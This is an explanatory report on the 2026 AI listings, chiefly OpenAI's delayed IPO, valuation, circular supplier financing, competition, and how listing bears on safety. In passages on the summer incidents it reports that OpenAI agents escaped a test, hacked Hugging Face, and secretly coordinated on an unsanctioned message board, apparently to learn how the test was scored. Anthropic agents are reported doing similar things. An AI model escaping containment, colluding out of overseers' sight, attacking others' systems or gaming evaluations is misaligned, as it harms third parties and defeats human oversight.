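The motives so far explain why a developer would list at some point, and the fear of being late could explain why three filed within a few months of one another. Fund managers often limit how much they hold in one industry, so to buy a new AI stock they may have to sell another. If SpaceX and Anthropic list first, some funds will have reached their limits by the time OpenAI does, and OpenAI may have to accept a lower price. The day after OpenAI announced its filing, Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* that the market would have to absorb three enormous offerings. SpaceX and Anthropic then sold nearly $200 billion of shares between them in under six months, including the stock that Anthropic placed privately with its suppliers.

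Going second also has advantages. Kat Liu of the research firm IPOX told Verdict that filing soon after SpaceX let Anthropic benefit from strong interest in AI "while the window remains favourable". Liu also thought Anthropic's valuation looked modest next to SpaceX's. Axios doubted the order would matter much, because most big institutions would end up owning all the large AI companies, but conceded that "momentum matters at the margins". Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings and are also advising OpenAI, so they have good reason to keep the three sales apart.

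Market conditions may matter more than rivals in deciding when to list. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, argued that OpenAI would eventually have to list to get full access to capital, but that markets had a decent chance of being worse by 2027 because long rises in share prices come to an end. On this view, a company should list while prices are high, even if no competitor is about to.

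The race to list first seems to have been a weak motive, at least for OpenAI, which let both rivals go ahead despite its executives' reported worries about Anthropic. It is harder to judge whether waiting hurt the company. Faisal reported that investors balked at OpenAI's private round in November, as one would expect if Anthropic had taken their money. But AI shares had also been falling that autumn, which would have made OpenAI harder to sell anyway.

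### Developers that did not list

Not all AI developers turned to public markets in 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as China's Alibaba and Tencent, train AI models inside companies that listed years ago and can pay for much of their compute from advertising, software or cloud revenue. Mistral in France, DeepSeek in China and Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, still appear to be private.

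The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed before the American companies, going public in Hong Kong in January 2026, months before SpaceX. Each raised well under $1 billion. xAI reached the stock market only as a division of SpaceX, which also needed money for rockets and satellites. With OpenAI's draft filing on hold, that leaves Anthropic as the only American company to list in 2026 chiefly as a frontier AI developer.

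At the start of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all trying to keep up with Google in compute without a parent company whose profits could pay for it. SpaceX became xAI's parent in February but was soon short of cash itself. By June even Google was trying to raise another $80 billion, which suggests that the cost of compute drove these companies to investors more than any fashion for listing did.

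## The case for waiting

OpenAI needs money for compute as much as its rivals do, yet it let them list first. Its executives have defended the wait by citing the freedom of being a private company and, since September 2026, safety. Press reports in June 2026 cited price instead.

### Freedom to make strange decisions

The oldest argument dates from June 2023, when investors valued OpenAI at nearly $30 billion. Altman told an audience in Abu Dhabi that he did not want Wall Street to sue him, and that there was a "nontrivial" chance OpenAI would one day have to make "a very strange decision", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* (Shin, 2023). He did not explain what the decision might be, but he connected it with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

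If OpenAI were listed and withheld a profitable model or halted training for months, it would have to report the lost sales within a few months, and its shares might fall. US courts rarely punish directors just because a decision lost money or was unpopular. Shareholders who sue a listed company usually allege that executives misled them, for instance by promising growth while planning a pause. OpenAI could therefore still make such unusual decisions after listing, but they would be more expensive and harder to prepare in private.

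Altman's later remarks were less specific. In November 2025 he said of a listing, "I assume it will happen someday", and added that the board had made no decision (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A month later he said he was "0%" excited about running a public company and that being public might be "really annoying" (Rogelberg, 2025). These December remarks expressed a personal preference more than an argument about the company's interests.

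He gave a fuller reason in his Slack message to staff, which Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026) dates to 8 June, the day OpenAI announced its filing. He wrote that if AI systems soon began to build better ones, "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time", according to PYMNTS. He also gave a reason to go public, which was OpenAI's need for money to build data centres. Semafor reported that around the same time he called for an international body that could coordinate AI developers, including by "slowing frontier development when needed". A company that expects to slow down has good reason not to promise public shareholders rapid growth.

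That summer, OpenAI paused some model training and tightened its monitoring after one of its agents escaped a test and hacked another company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Another person who spoke to Axios expected "market pressures" to help determine how long such efforts last, though private companies face those pressures too.

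Even as a private company, OpenAI also has shareholders who want a return. Investors have put in more than $180 billion, by Garfinkle's count. In September 2026, Altman said the company had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure", with a nonprofit in control, so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", as Ma reported. OpenAI could keep that structure after a listing, so if it protects such decisions, staying private adds less protection than Altman's earlier remarks imply.

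### Holding out for $1 trillion

In June 2026, OpenAI's advisers gave Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less, according to a New York Times report summarized by Quartz. SpaceX's shares had just dropped well below their peak, and the advisers doubted that small investors would want OpenAI's shares at the price Altman wanted. Altman rejected any lower figure as a "nonstarter". The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* notes that the Times relied on three people involved in the discussions.

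Neither summary gives the lower valuation the advisers proposed. At the March round's valuation of $852 billion, raising $60 billion would have cost the existing owners about 7% of the company, compared with 6% at $1 trillion. That difference, worth roughly $10 billion, is small next to a $600 billion compute plan and hardly justifies a long delay by itself. Altman may have cared more about later deals, since a low first price can make it more expensive to raise money again or pay staff in shares. A low price would also have left the March investors with little or no gain.

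The price would also depend on how ready the business looked. By May, Friar favoured 2027 while Altman was pushing for late 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*, which relies on other outlets' reporting. An extra year would give revenue time to catch up with spending commitments. Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets* put those commitments at $1.15 trillion and argued that investors needed "several more quarters of clean execution" before they could judge the company. Rolfes treated Altman and Friar's public disagreement over spending as a warning sign.

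The second-quarter results supported Friar's caution. Revenue rose 18% from the previous quarter to $6.7 billion, but the operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal. A prospectus published that autumn would have had to include those figures.

OpenAI could also afford to wait. Friar told staff that an IPO was just "another fundraise" and that the $122 billion round in March gave the company flexibility. Altman's June message announced a sale of staff shares at $687.69 each, which gave employees another way to get cash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*.

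### An "ill-advised moment"

Altman told Fortune on 11 September that OpenAI had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He also said that society needed time to deal with AI models "at each level of capability", and that he was happy to delay the listing for this.

Fortune ran several articles on this one interview. The headline of Garfinkle's column says markets "aren't the culprit", but the column doesn't quote Altman saying so. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes safety concerns as only "contributing to" the delay.

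Three days before the interview, the researcher Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The public was already alarmed because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. A report by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

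On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) also reports more than a dozen private suits. California sued on 16 November, alleging that poor safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

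The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, which is small compared with its losses. Investors would probably worry more about the Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in Europe.

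Altman's remarks suggest that OpenAI wanted time to make its models safer before taking on public shareholders. But safety incidents can also delay a listing by making the shares harder to sell, so the safety reason may be partly about price. OpenAI was also asking private investors for money that September, and they would face the same risks.

### What a prospectus would have to disclose

SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the main risks of buying the shares and any important legal proceedings. For each case, the company must give the court, the parties, the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants. It must include cases it knows a government is planning to bring, but may leave out claims for damages below 10% of its current assets, counting similar suits together. OpenAI has raised so much money that this threshold is probably billions of dollars, so the prospectus might omit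 some of the private suits, though it would almost certainly include California's. OpenAI could hardly avoid listing the possible EU investigation as a risk, even before the Commission opens it.

OpenAI would also have to disclose that its agents had attacked another company and explain what it had changed since. Warning only that such an attack might happen would not be enough, because a US appeals court ruled in a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already come true. If an important statement in the prospectus proved false, buyers could sue without showing that OpenAI had meant to deceive them.

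Accounting rules also require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate the amount. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company must still describe it in the notes to its accounts.

A new incident during the sale could do more damage than an old one. If agents escaped again after OpenAI published its prospectus but before it set a price, the company would have to update the document and might have to postpone the offering. In September, less than two months after the break-in, OpenAI could not be confident of avoiding this. But Anthropic sold its shares in November despite similar incidents of its own, so disclosing such incidents does not necessarily prevent a listing.

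### Which reason fits the dates

The plan had shifted towards 2027 before the break-in. The June reports gave price and market conditions as the reasons. Smillie (2026) reported that when Altman was asked on 9 July whether OpenAI would list that year, he replied "I don't know". In August, when the break-in was public and some training was paused, Friar said a 2026 listing was still possible if the business kept growing fast. Neither account of her remarks mentions a safety condition. The October and November lawsuits came after Altman's interview, so they cannot explain what he said in it.

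Stan (2026) writes in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that the date had stayed the same through "at least three different accounts of why", namely valuation, readiness and safety. Stan places Friar's staff meeting before the June reports when it actually took place in August, but the error does not affect the criticism. Stan also concedes that a late explanation can still be true.

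Some evidence favours Altman. Seventeen days before the Times reported his demand for a $1 trillion valuation, he told staff that rapid AI progress might justify a delay, and he had made a version of the argument in 2023. Price alone is also a poor explanation for the delay. In September OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more from private investors, far above the figure Altman had insisted on in June, yet it still ruled out listing that year. But he may have doubted that public investors would pay as much, since markets were, as Ma noted, still choppy.

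Price and readiness best explain why OpenAI moved towards 2027. Safety may explain why Altman gave up on a 2026 listing in September, but less than four months of the year remained, so he lost little by waiting. He did not specify what would have to improve before the time was right. By early December, OpenAI faced more lawsuits and a possible EU investigation, yet it still planned to list in the first half of 2027. If safety had been the main obstacle, the date would probably have slipped further.

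### What waiting costs

Rolfes called the offering "the IPO that cannot afford to wait", although Morningstar doubted that OpenAI would be ready to list in 2026. They can both be right if OpenAI was unready and delay would hurt it. Investors often value a company by comparing its multiple, which is its valuation divided by its revenue or profit, with those of similar listed companies. By letting Anthropic list first, OpenAI gave up the chance to set the benchmark for that comparison, a loss Morningstar had called "the real cost of waiting".

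OpenAI already compared poorly with Anthropic, which made a small operating profit on about $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter, while OpenAI's loss exceeded its revenue. A high price for Anthropic could still help OpenAI by showing that the public will pay for AI shares, but buyers would want to know why the loss-making company deserved a similar multiple.

A delay may also hold up other companies' listings. Brian White, a technology banker at Piper Sandler, told Morningstar that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to list before other software companies could follow.

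SoftBank had more to lose. Its shares fell as much as 13% in a day on the June news, Dina reported. Quartz called it the largest intraday drop in more than three months, while The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, called it the steepest since August 2024. SoftBank expected to have invested about $65 billion in OpenAI by October and had taken out a $40 billion bridge loan, due in March 2027, to help pay for it. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at Resona Holdings, told Bloomberg that a listing would give much of SoftBank's portfolio a visible market price. That could narrow the conglomerate discount, the gap between a holding company's market value and the value of its assets.

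Listing in late 2026 might not have let SoftBank sell shares in time to repay the loan. With a 180-day lock-up, OpenAI would have had to list by about 2 October for SoftBank to be able to sell by the end of March 2027. A listing could still have helped SoftBank replace the loan, because banks lend more readily against shares with a daily market price. Under the current plan, the loan could fall due before OpenAI lists. But the November round valued OpenAI well above its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, so shareholders with no loan to repay had less reason to object to the wait.

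## The case that the price is too high

Waiting suits OpenAI's owners only if investors will still pay as much for its shares in 2027. Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have warned that the prices of AI companies could fall sharply. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

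These institutions worry about AI companies as a group and about the banks and funds exposed to them, but none of their warnings includes a valuation of OpenAI. There are four narrower arguments that OpenAI's own price is too high: its suppliers pay for much of its spending, rivals are taking its customers, cheap models catch up within months, and its costs grow with use.

### Suppliers that pay their own customer

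In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion immediately and the rest when certain conditions were met. At the same time, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud. The chipmaker Nvidia promised another $30 billion, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*. The two suppliers accounted for $80 billion of a $110 billion funding round. Critics call such deals circular financing, because the supplier gives money to a customer who then spends it on the supplier's products.

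A simplified example shows why this can mislead investors. A cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the $10 billion on cloud services that cost $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, a $4 billion profit and a shareholding worth $10 billion, but it has $6 billion less cash. In effect, it has swapped $6 billion of chips, electricity and labour for shares. If the shares are worth $10 billion, it has gained $4 billion. If they turn out to be worthless, it has lost $6 billion, and writing them off wipes out the profit it reported earlier.

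Amazon's deal with OpenAI is only partly circular. Amazon's $50 billion investment would cover 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has agreed to spend on its cloud, so the other $88 billion has to come from customers, lenders or other investors. If OpenAI spends the additional $100 billion evenly, Amazon's first $15 billion would pay for about 14 months of that spending. Nvidia's money returns to it less directly. OpenAI uses Nvidia's chips partly through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, so it pays those companies, which have bought the chips from Nvidia.

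The sales are real in the sense that Amazon supplies computing power and OpenAI uses it. But the sales figures don't show how much of the demand would survive if investors stopped paying for it. OpenAI's second-quarter results give a rough idea. Customers covered roughly 35% of its costs, which were about $19 billion. Some of the rest may have been staff pay in shares, which uses no cash, but investors were clearly paying for a large part of what OpenAI bought.

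The ECB's researchers conclude that these deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. A higher price for an AI developer also makes suppliers that own stakes in it look more profitable. Alphabet and Amazon, for example, have reported gains from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic.

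OpenAI is the customer in these deals, so they add little to its revenue, but they could still raise its share price. Suppose Amazon makes a 30% profit, or $30 billion, on the additional $100 billion contract. If it had to invest $50 billion in OpenAI to win that contract, its shares could lose 60% of their value before it was worse off. A pension fund that paid the same price for its shares would have no contract profit to offset its losses. Amazon's profit may offset less than this, though, because OpenAI might not be able to pay its cloud bill if its shares had fallen by 60%.

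The evidence that suppliers set OpenAI's price is weaker for the latest private round. Dina reported that the United Arab Emirates and Coatue were leading that round in October. Coatue is an investment firm that sells OpenAI neither chips nor cloud services, so it has no supply contract whose revenue would offset overpaying for shares.

### How large the circle is, and how a fall would spread

In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (2026), Athanasios Vamvakidis and Jason Wu of the IMF review 14 circular deals made since 2023. AI companies received about $300 billion in share investments and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised purchases, or about 68 cents of financing for every dollar of purchases. The $1.4 trillion covers deals across the industry and is not the same figure as Altman's spending plan of that size. In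 November the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026).

Newspapers often print these figures beside larger totals that measure something else. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear as debt in big technology companies' accounts, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Bank of England's estimate was more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

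| Institution | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 | Shares and debt in 14 circular deals since 2023 | About $950 billion |
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven companies | Over $3 trillion |
| ECB, November 2026 | Off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, including Anthropic | Over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England, November 2026 | Debt and off-balance-sheet commitments at six cloud companies, including SpaceX | Just over $4 trillion |

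Only the IMF's figure measures circular deals. The other three include ordinary contracts, such as a lease on a data centre that has not opened. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was their own leases and orders, while about 4% was guarantees for other companies. A headline about $3 trillion or $4 trillion is therefore poor evidence that AI companies are propping each other up.

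On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England warned about both the size and the structure of AI financing, which it called "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). It also raised a newer concern, that Nvidia backs companies along its own supply chain. In July, the Bank had already questioned whether AI companies could make money, according to Radio Royal's *financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence bank of england says*.

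A fall could start with a disappointing year at OpenAI. Investors would offer it less money, and it would try to cut or renegotiate its orders. Its cloud suppliers would then lower their sales forecasts and order fewer chips, which would hurt Nvidia. Suppliers that own OpenAI shares would have to write them down at the same time. Data centre owners often borrow against rent promised by technology companies, so their lenders would suffer too. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reported that Wu has called the combination a "triple whammy". The IMF article lists three similar effects: lower revenue forecasts, lower values for investments and weaker debt.

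The losses might spread beyond AI companies. The Bank of England expects that in a severe shock, investors who lost money on shares could sell government bonds to reduce their borrowing. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that opaque financing can make a sell-off worse because investors don't know who holds the risk. Some lenders are already nervous. Faisal reports that bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's cloud suppliers, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar.

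The main danger for buyers of OpenAI's shares is that the company's sources of money could fail together. OpenAI depends on suppliers such as Amazon and Nvidia for both computing power and investment. If demand for AI fell, these suppliers would have less to invest just when OpenAI needed the money most.

Suppliers have financed their customers for more than a century, as defenders of these deals can point out, and the practice works when the customer has an income. General Motors set up a lending arm in 1919 so that people could buy its cars on credit, and aircraft and machinery makers have done much the same. But in the late 1990s the equipment maker Lucent promised about $8 billion in financing to phone companies, many of them young and unprofitable. Several went bankrupt, and Lucent lost both the loans and the customers.

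OpenAI falls somewhere between these cases. It has far more income than Lucent's start-ups did, with more than 50 million paying subscribers in February, but it spends much more than it earns. Amazon and Nvidia bought shares that month rather than lending, so OpenAI can't default on that money. This makes a sudden bankruptcy less likely and leaves more of the risk with the suppliers' shareholders.

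Official opinion on the danger has also shifted within the year. In April the IMF said circular financing's impact on financial stability "appears modest currently", and the Bank of England found that November's swings in AI shares had done little damage to other markets. The argument still shows that orders for chips and cloud services are a poor measure of user demand, and that the price could drop quickly if demand is lower than investors expect, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is worth less than $1 trillion.

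### Several companies priced to win

The Associated Press described Anthropic as OpenAI's fiercest competitor when OpenAI filed its draft prospectus. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about 70% higher than OpenAI's. Google competes with both, and its advertising profits let it keep prices low for longer than a company that depends on investors' money.

Amazon, one of OpenAI's backers, had invested at least $8 billion in Anthropic before it bought into OpenAI. On the day of the February deal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told CNBC that OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners", but added that Amazon still had a very strong relationship with Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. Unlike someone who buys only OpenAI's shares, Amazon can profit whichever of the two companies does better.

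*The Big Market Delusion* (2020), by the finance professors Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran, explains how a large new market leads to high prices. The founders and backers of each company overestimate its chance of winning the market. Each valuation may look reasonable alone, but together they assume more sales than the whole market can provide. If investors price two companies as though each will take 60% of a market, at least one of those prices is too high, however fast the market grows.

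Cornell and Damodaran wrote their paper before ChatGPT existed, so it makes an argument about new markets and isn't evidence about OpenAI. Investors have recently valued OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $2.75 trillion, not counting Google's AI business or SpaceX's. The paper's argument suggests that anyone who thinks $1 trillion is a fair price for OpenAI should be able to say what share of the market it will have, and which of its rivals is overpriced as a result.

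Cloud computing is the best counterexample. Amazon had about 30% of that market in early 2026, Microsoft about 20% and Google 13%, according to Tom's Hardware. All three have built very large businesses. OpenAI could likewise lose share to Anthropic for years and still grow if the market expands quickly enough.

But cloud customers find it hard to leave because they have built their systems around one supplier. Switching between AI models is often much easier, and Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several developers side by side. To make switching harder, OpenAI is working with Amazon on software that lets AI agents remember earlier work and connect to a company's data and tools. A business that had run its agents this way for two years would have more to lose by moving to Claude. It won't be clear how well such products keep customers until they have been in use for some time.

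### Free models a few months behind

A second group of competitors, the developers of open-weight models, lets anyone download and run its models, so many cloud companies can offer the same model and compete on price. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

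This limits how long OpenAI can charge extra for a new model. If a model cost $6 billion to train and customers stopped paying a premium after three months, OpenAI would have to earn back $2 billion a month, or $1 billion a month if the premium lasted six months. The ECB lists competition from cheaper AI models among the risks that could undermine current valuations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

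Raschka's three-month estimate is based on benchmark scores, and other measures give a longer lead. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A small gap can also matter a lot to customers. On Amazon's own coding test, its Ergo model passed 65% of tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost, The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

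Ergo therefore failed more than twice as often. If the better model costs $1 a task and the cheaper one 10 cents, the better model saves money overall whenever a failure costs more than $4.50 to fix. A programmer's time costs far more than that, so companies have good reason to keep paying for the best model when they write software. They have much less reason to pay for it when sorting customer emails, where a mistake may cost only a few cents.

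Most of ChatGPT's users don't choose a model by its test scores. More than 900 million people used it each week in February, and few of them would download a model to save money. Open-weight models therefore threaten OpenAI more in the business market, particularly for routine work, than among consumers. Still, Amazon is giving away a rival product, which is awkward for OpenAI because Amazon has promised it $50 billion.

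### A bill that grows with use

Investors pay a high multiple of an ordinary software company's revenue because extra customers add almost nothing to its costs. OpenAI's computing costs rise with use, so a similar multiple is harder to justify. A subscriber who pays $20 a month might cost it $5 if they ask a few questions, or $40 if they keep an agent working all day. In February, OpenAI also had about 17 non-subscribers for each subscriber, and most of those non-subscribers paid nothing, so rapid growth in users can increase its losses.

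OpenAI can limit heavy use or charge more for it, and it already bills many business customers by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Its better defence is that the cost of a given level of ability falls fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. The evidence from 2026 is patchier. Ergo's tenfold price advantage comes with lower quality. Amazon says its Trainium chips cut costs by 30 to 40% compared with similar Nvidia systems, but it sells the chips. Tom's Hardware also notes that moving work off Nvidia's software means rewriting a lot of code.

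Falling unit costs have not yet reduced OpenAI's total bill for running its models. The bill rose steeply in 2025 because more people used the models and newer ones do more computation on each request. Customers tend to move to the newest model rather than pay less for last year's.

OpenAI's rivals also benefit from cheaper computing. If their costs halve along with OpenAI's, competition may force all of them to pass the saving on to customers. OpenAI keeps the saving only where customers have a reason to stay with it at a higher price. The fall in costs that answers the fourth argument also strengthens the third, because it makes good free models cheaper to run.

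OpenAI's long contracts are another risk. It has promised Amazon a fixed sum over eight years, during which computing power will probably become much cheaper. The agreement covers both the current Trainium3 chips and Trainium4, due in 2027, so OpenAI will at least get newer equipment. Amazon's announcement does not disclose whether the price falls as the chips improve. If the price doesn't fall, a competitor that signs its contracts later could rent the same computing power for less and undercut OpenAI.

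## Would a listed OpenAI be less safe or more accountable?

Some former employees, civil society groups and AI safety researchers worry that after a listing, investors would push OpenAI to release models sooner. Securities lawyers and disclosure campaigners expect a listing to make public what outsiders now learn mostly from leaks. A few critics hold both views because they distrust shareholders' influence but want the facts a prospectus would provide.

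### How shareholders might hurry a developer

In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) write as members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. They expect an "inevitable tension" between shareholders' returns and OpenAI's charitable obligations, and think it will hurt ordinary investors. The coalition wants the SEC to "pause or condition" the offering until OpenAI discloses its governance risks. *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsher review published a year after the 2025 reorganization, argues that nobody could realistically have expected OpenAI to put its mission first, partly because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

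In May 2026, former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley and several AI safety nonprofits warned investors of "unpriced risks" at SpaceX's AI division, xAI, according to WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s IPO*. They also used the IPO to seek more information about xAI's safety practices.

Pay is one way shareholders could influence the people who build the models. OpenAI already pays its staff partly in shares, so a listing would mainly change how often they see the price and how easily they can sell. An employee with $5 million of listed shares would lose $500,000 on paper the day a delay cut the price by 10%. In a private company, the same employee might not learn the new value until the next funding round. Altman received no shares in the 2025 reorganization, so this incentive probably applies more to his colleagues. Outsiders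 may find the incentive hard to check, because the SEC has proposed requiring companies to detail the pay of fewer senior officers, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*.

Fortune expected quarterly results to complicate OpenAI's aim of developing safe AI. Quarterly results create deadlines. If a launch slips from 25 June to 5 July, the business hardly suffers, but the first sales move into the next quarter's report and the company may miss its forecast. The SEC proposed in May 2026 to let companies report every six months instead. *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new form would require the same kinds of information as the quarterly one. If OpenAI chose to report every six months, it would face fewer deadlines, but the public would wait longer for its figures.

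A listed OpenAI would also risk being sued by its shareholders. When a listed company's shares fall sharply on bad news, lawyers often sue on behalf of everyone who bought at the higher price. A delay alone gives them no case, but a false statement can. If the statement raised the share price by $10 and investors bought 300 million shares at that price, they could claim up to $3 billion. In 2024, US investors filed 14 class actions over misleading statements about AI, twice as many as in 2023, according to *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025).

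The threat of such suits discourages lying but can also make companies less candid. The Washington Examiner complains in *Make IPOs great again* that it gives companies "a constant incentive to over-lawyer every public statement". Much of what outsiders know about dangerous models comes from reports that developers publish voluntarily, and a cautious lawyer might advise a listed company to publish less. Anthropic told investors that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

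A developer that openly promises to stop work when a model looks dangerous may get a lower price for its shares. Axios thought some investors would pay less for Anthropic's shares because its directors must weigh the public benefit against profit. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company in its prospectus, so it played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He says the prospectus showed that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But Anthropic delayed training its next model soon after listing, so a prospectus may be a poor guide to what a company will do.

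Private companies feel much of this pressure too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt. Altman was back within five days. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, points out that Anthropic was still private when it dropped its commitment to pause that February. Critics of listing can reply that Anthropic was already considering going public by then.

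### A dangerous ability found a month before launch

Suppose a listed AI developer has 10 billion shares trading at $100 each. It has told investors to expect a new model on 1 June, and analysts forecast that the model will bring in $2 billion in its first three months. On 1 May the company's testers find that the model can break into the control systems of power stations without expert help.

The testers report their discovery to the head of safety, who tells the chief executive and the lawyers. The directors responsible for safety probably hear about it within days. If the discovery is important enough to move the share price, none of these people can legally trade on it while it is secret.

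Shareholders would probably hear nothing at this stage. US law requires a listed company to promptly report only a fixed list of events, and a discovery in testing is not on it. But the company also must not leave out facts if doing so would make its other statements misleading. Once executives know that the model will miss 1 June, they can't keep repeating that date to investors.

Staff who object to releasing the model can complain internally, and anyone who thinks the company is misleading investors can go to the SEC, which pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties. Executives or directors can postpone the launch. Shareholders don't vote on product releases, so they can only sell their shares, sue, or vote against directors later. At OpenAI even that vote would have little effect, because the Foundation largely controls who sits on the board.

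A three-month delay would cost the company up to $2 billion in revenue, minus what it saved by not running the model. If the shares fell 5% on the news, shareholders would lose $50 billion on paper, 25 times as much. The lower price would hurt the company mainly if it had to sell shares. To raise $60 billion, it would have to issue about 632 million shares at $95 each instead of 600 million at $100, which would reduce existing owners' stake by an extra 0.3% of the company. The company could therefore afford the delay, even though it would look very expensive to employees and directors who own shares.

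The company could instead launch on time and block the dangerous ability. This may be the most likely outcome, and the hardest for outsiders to judge, because they would not know how well the block works. If the company announced that testing had found no serious danger and an attacker then used the model to shut down a power station, investors would have a strong case for fraud. Their case would be much weaker if the company had published nothing about its tests, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone does not support the most common kind of securities fraud claim.

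A private developer would lose the same revenue but would have no daily share price to watch. If it were raising money that month, though, a handful of investors could withdraw tens of billions of dollars, which might frighten its executives more than a 5% fall in share price would.

### What a listing forces into the open

Supporters of listing point first to how little private companies have to disclose. In *How to Make IPOs Great Again* (2026), the securities lawyers Lehot and Daugherty write that private markets now hold about $8.5 trillion and require almost none of the disclosure that public markets do. *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), on a law journal's blog, adds that no single regulator oversees AI developers, since state privacy laws cover part of what they do and federal consumer protection law covers another part. The post predicted that the first filing by OpenAI or Anthropic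 would begin to close this gap.

A listed OpenAI would have to publish yearly accounts and disclose any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive or an owner of more than 5% of its shares had a significant interest. Microsoft owns far more than 5%, so the rule would probably cover its contracts with OpenAI.

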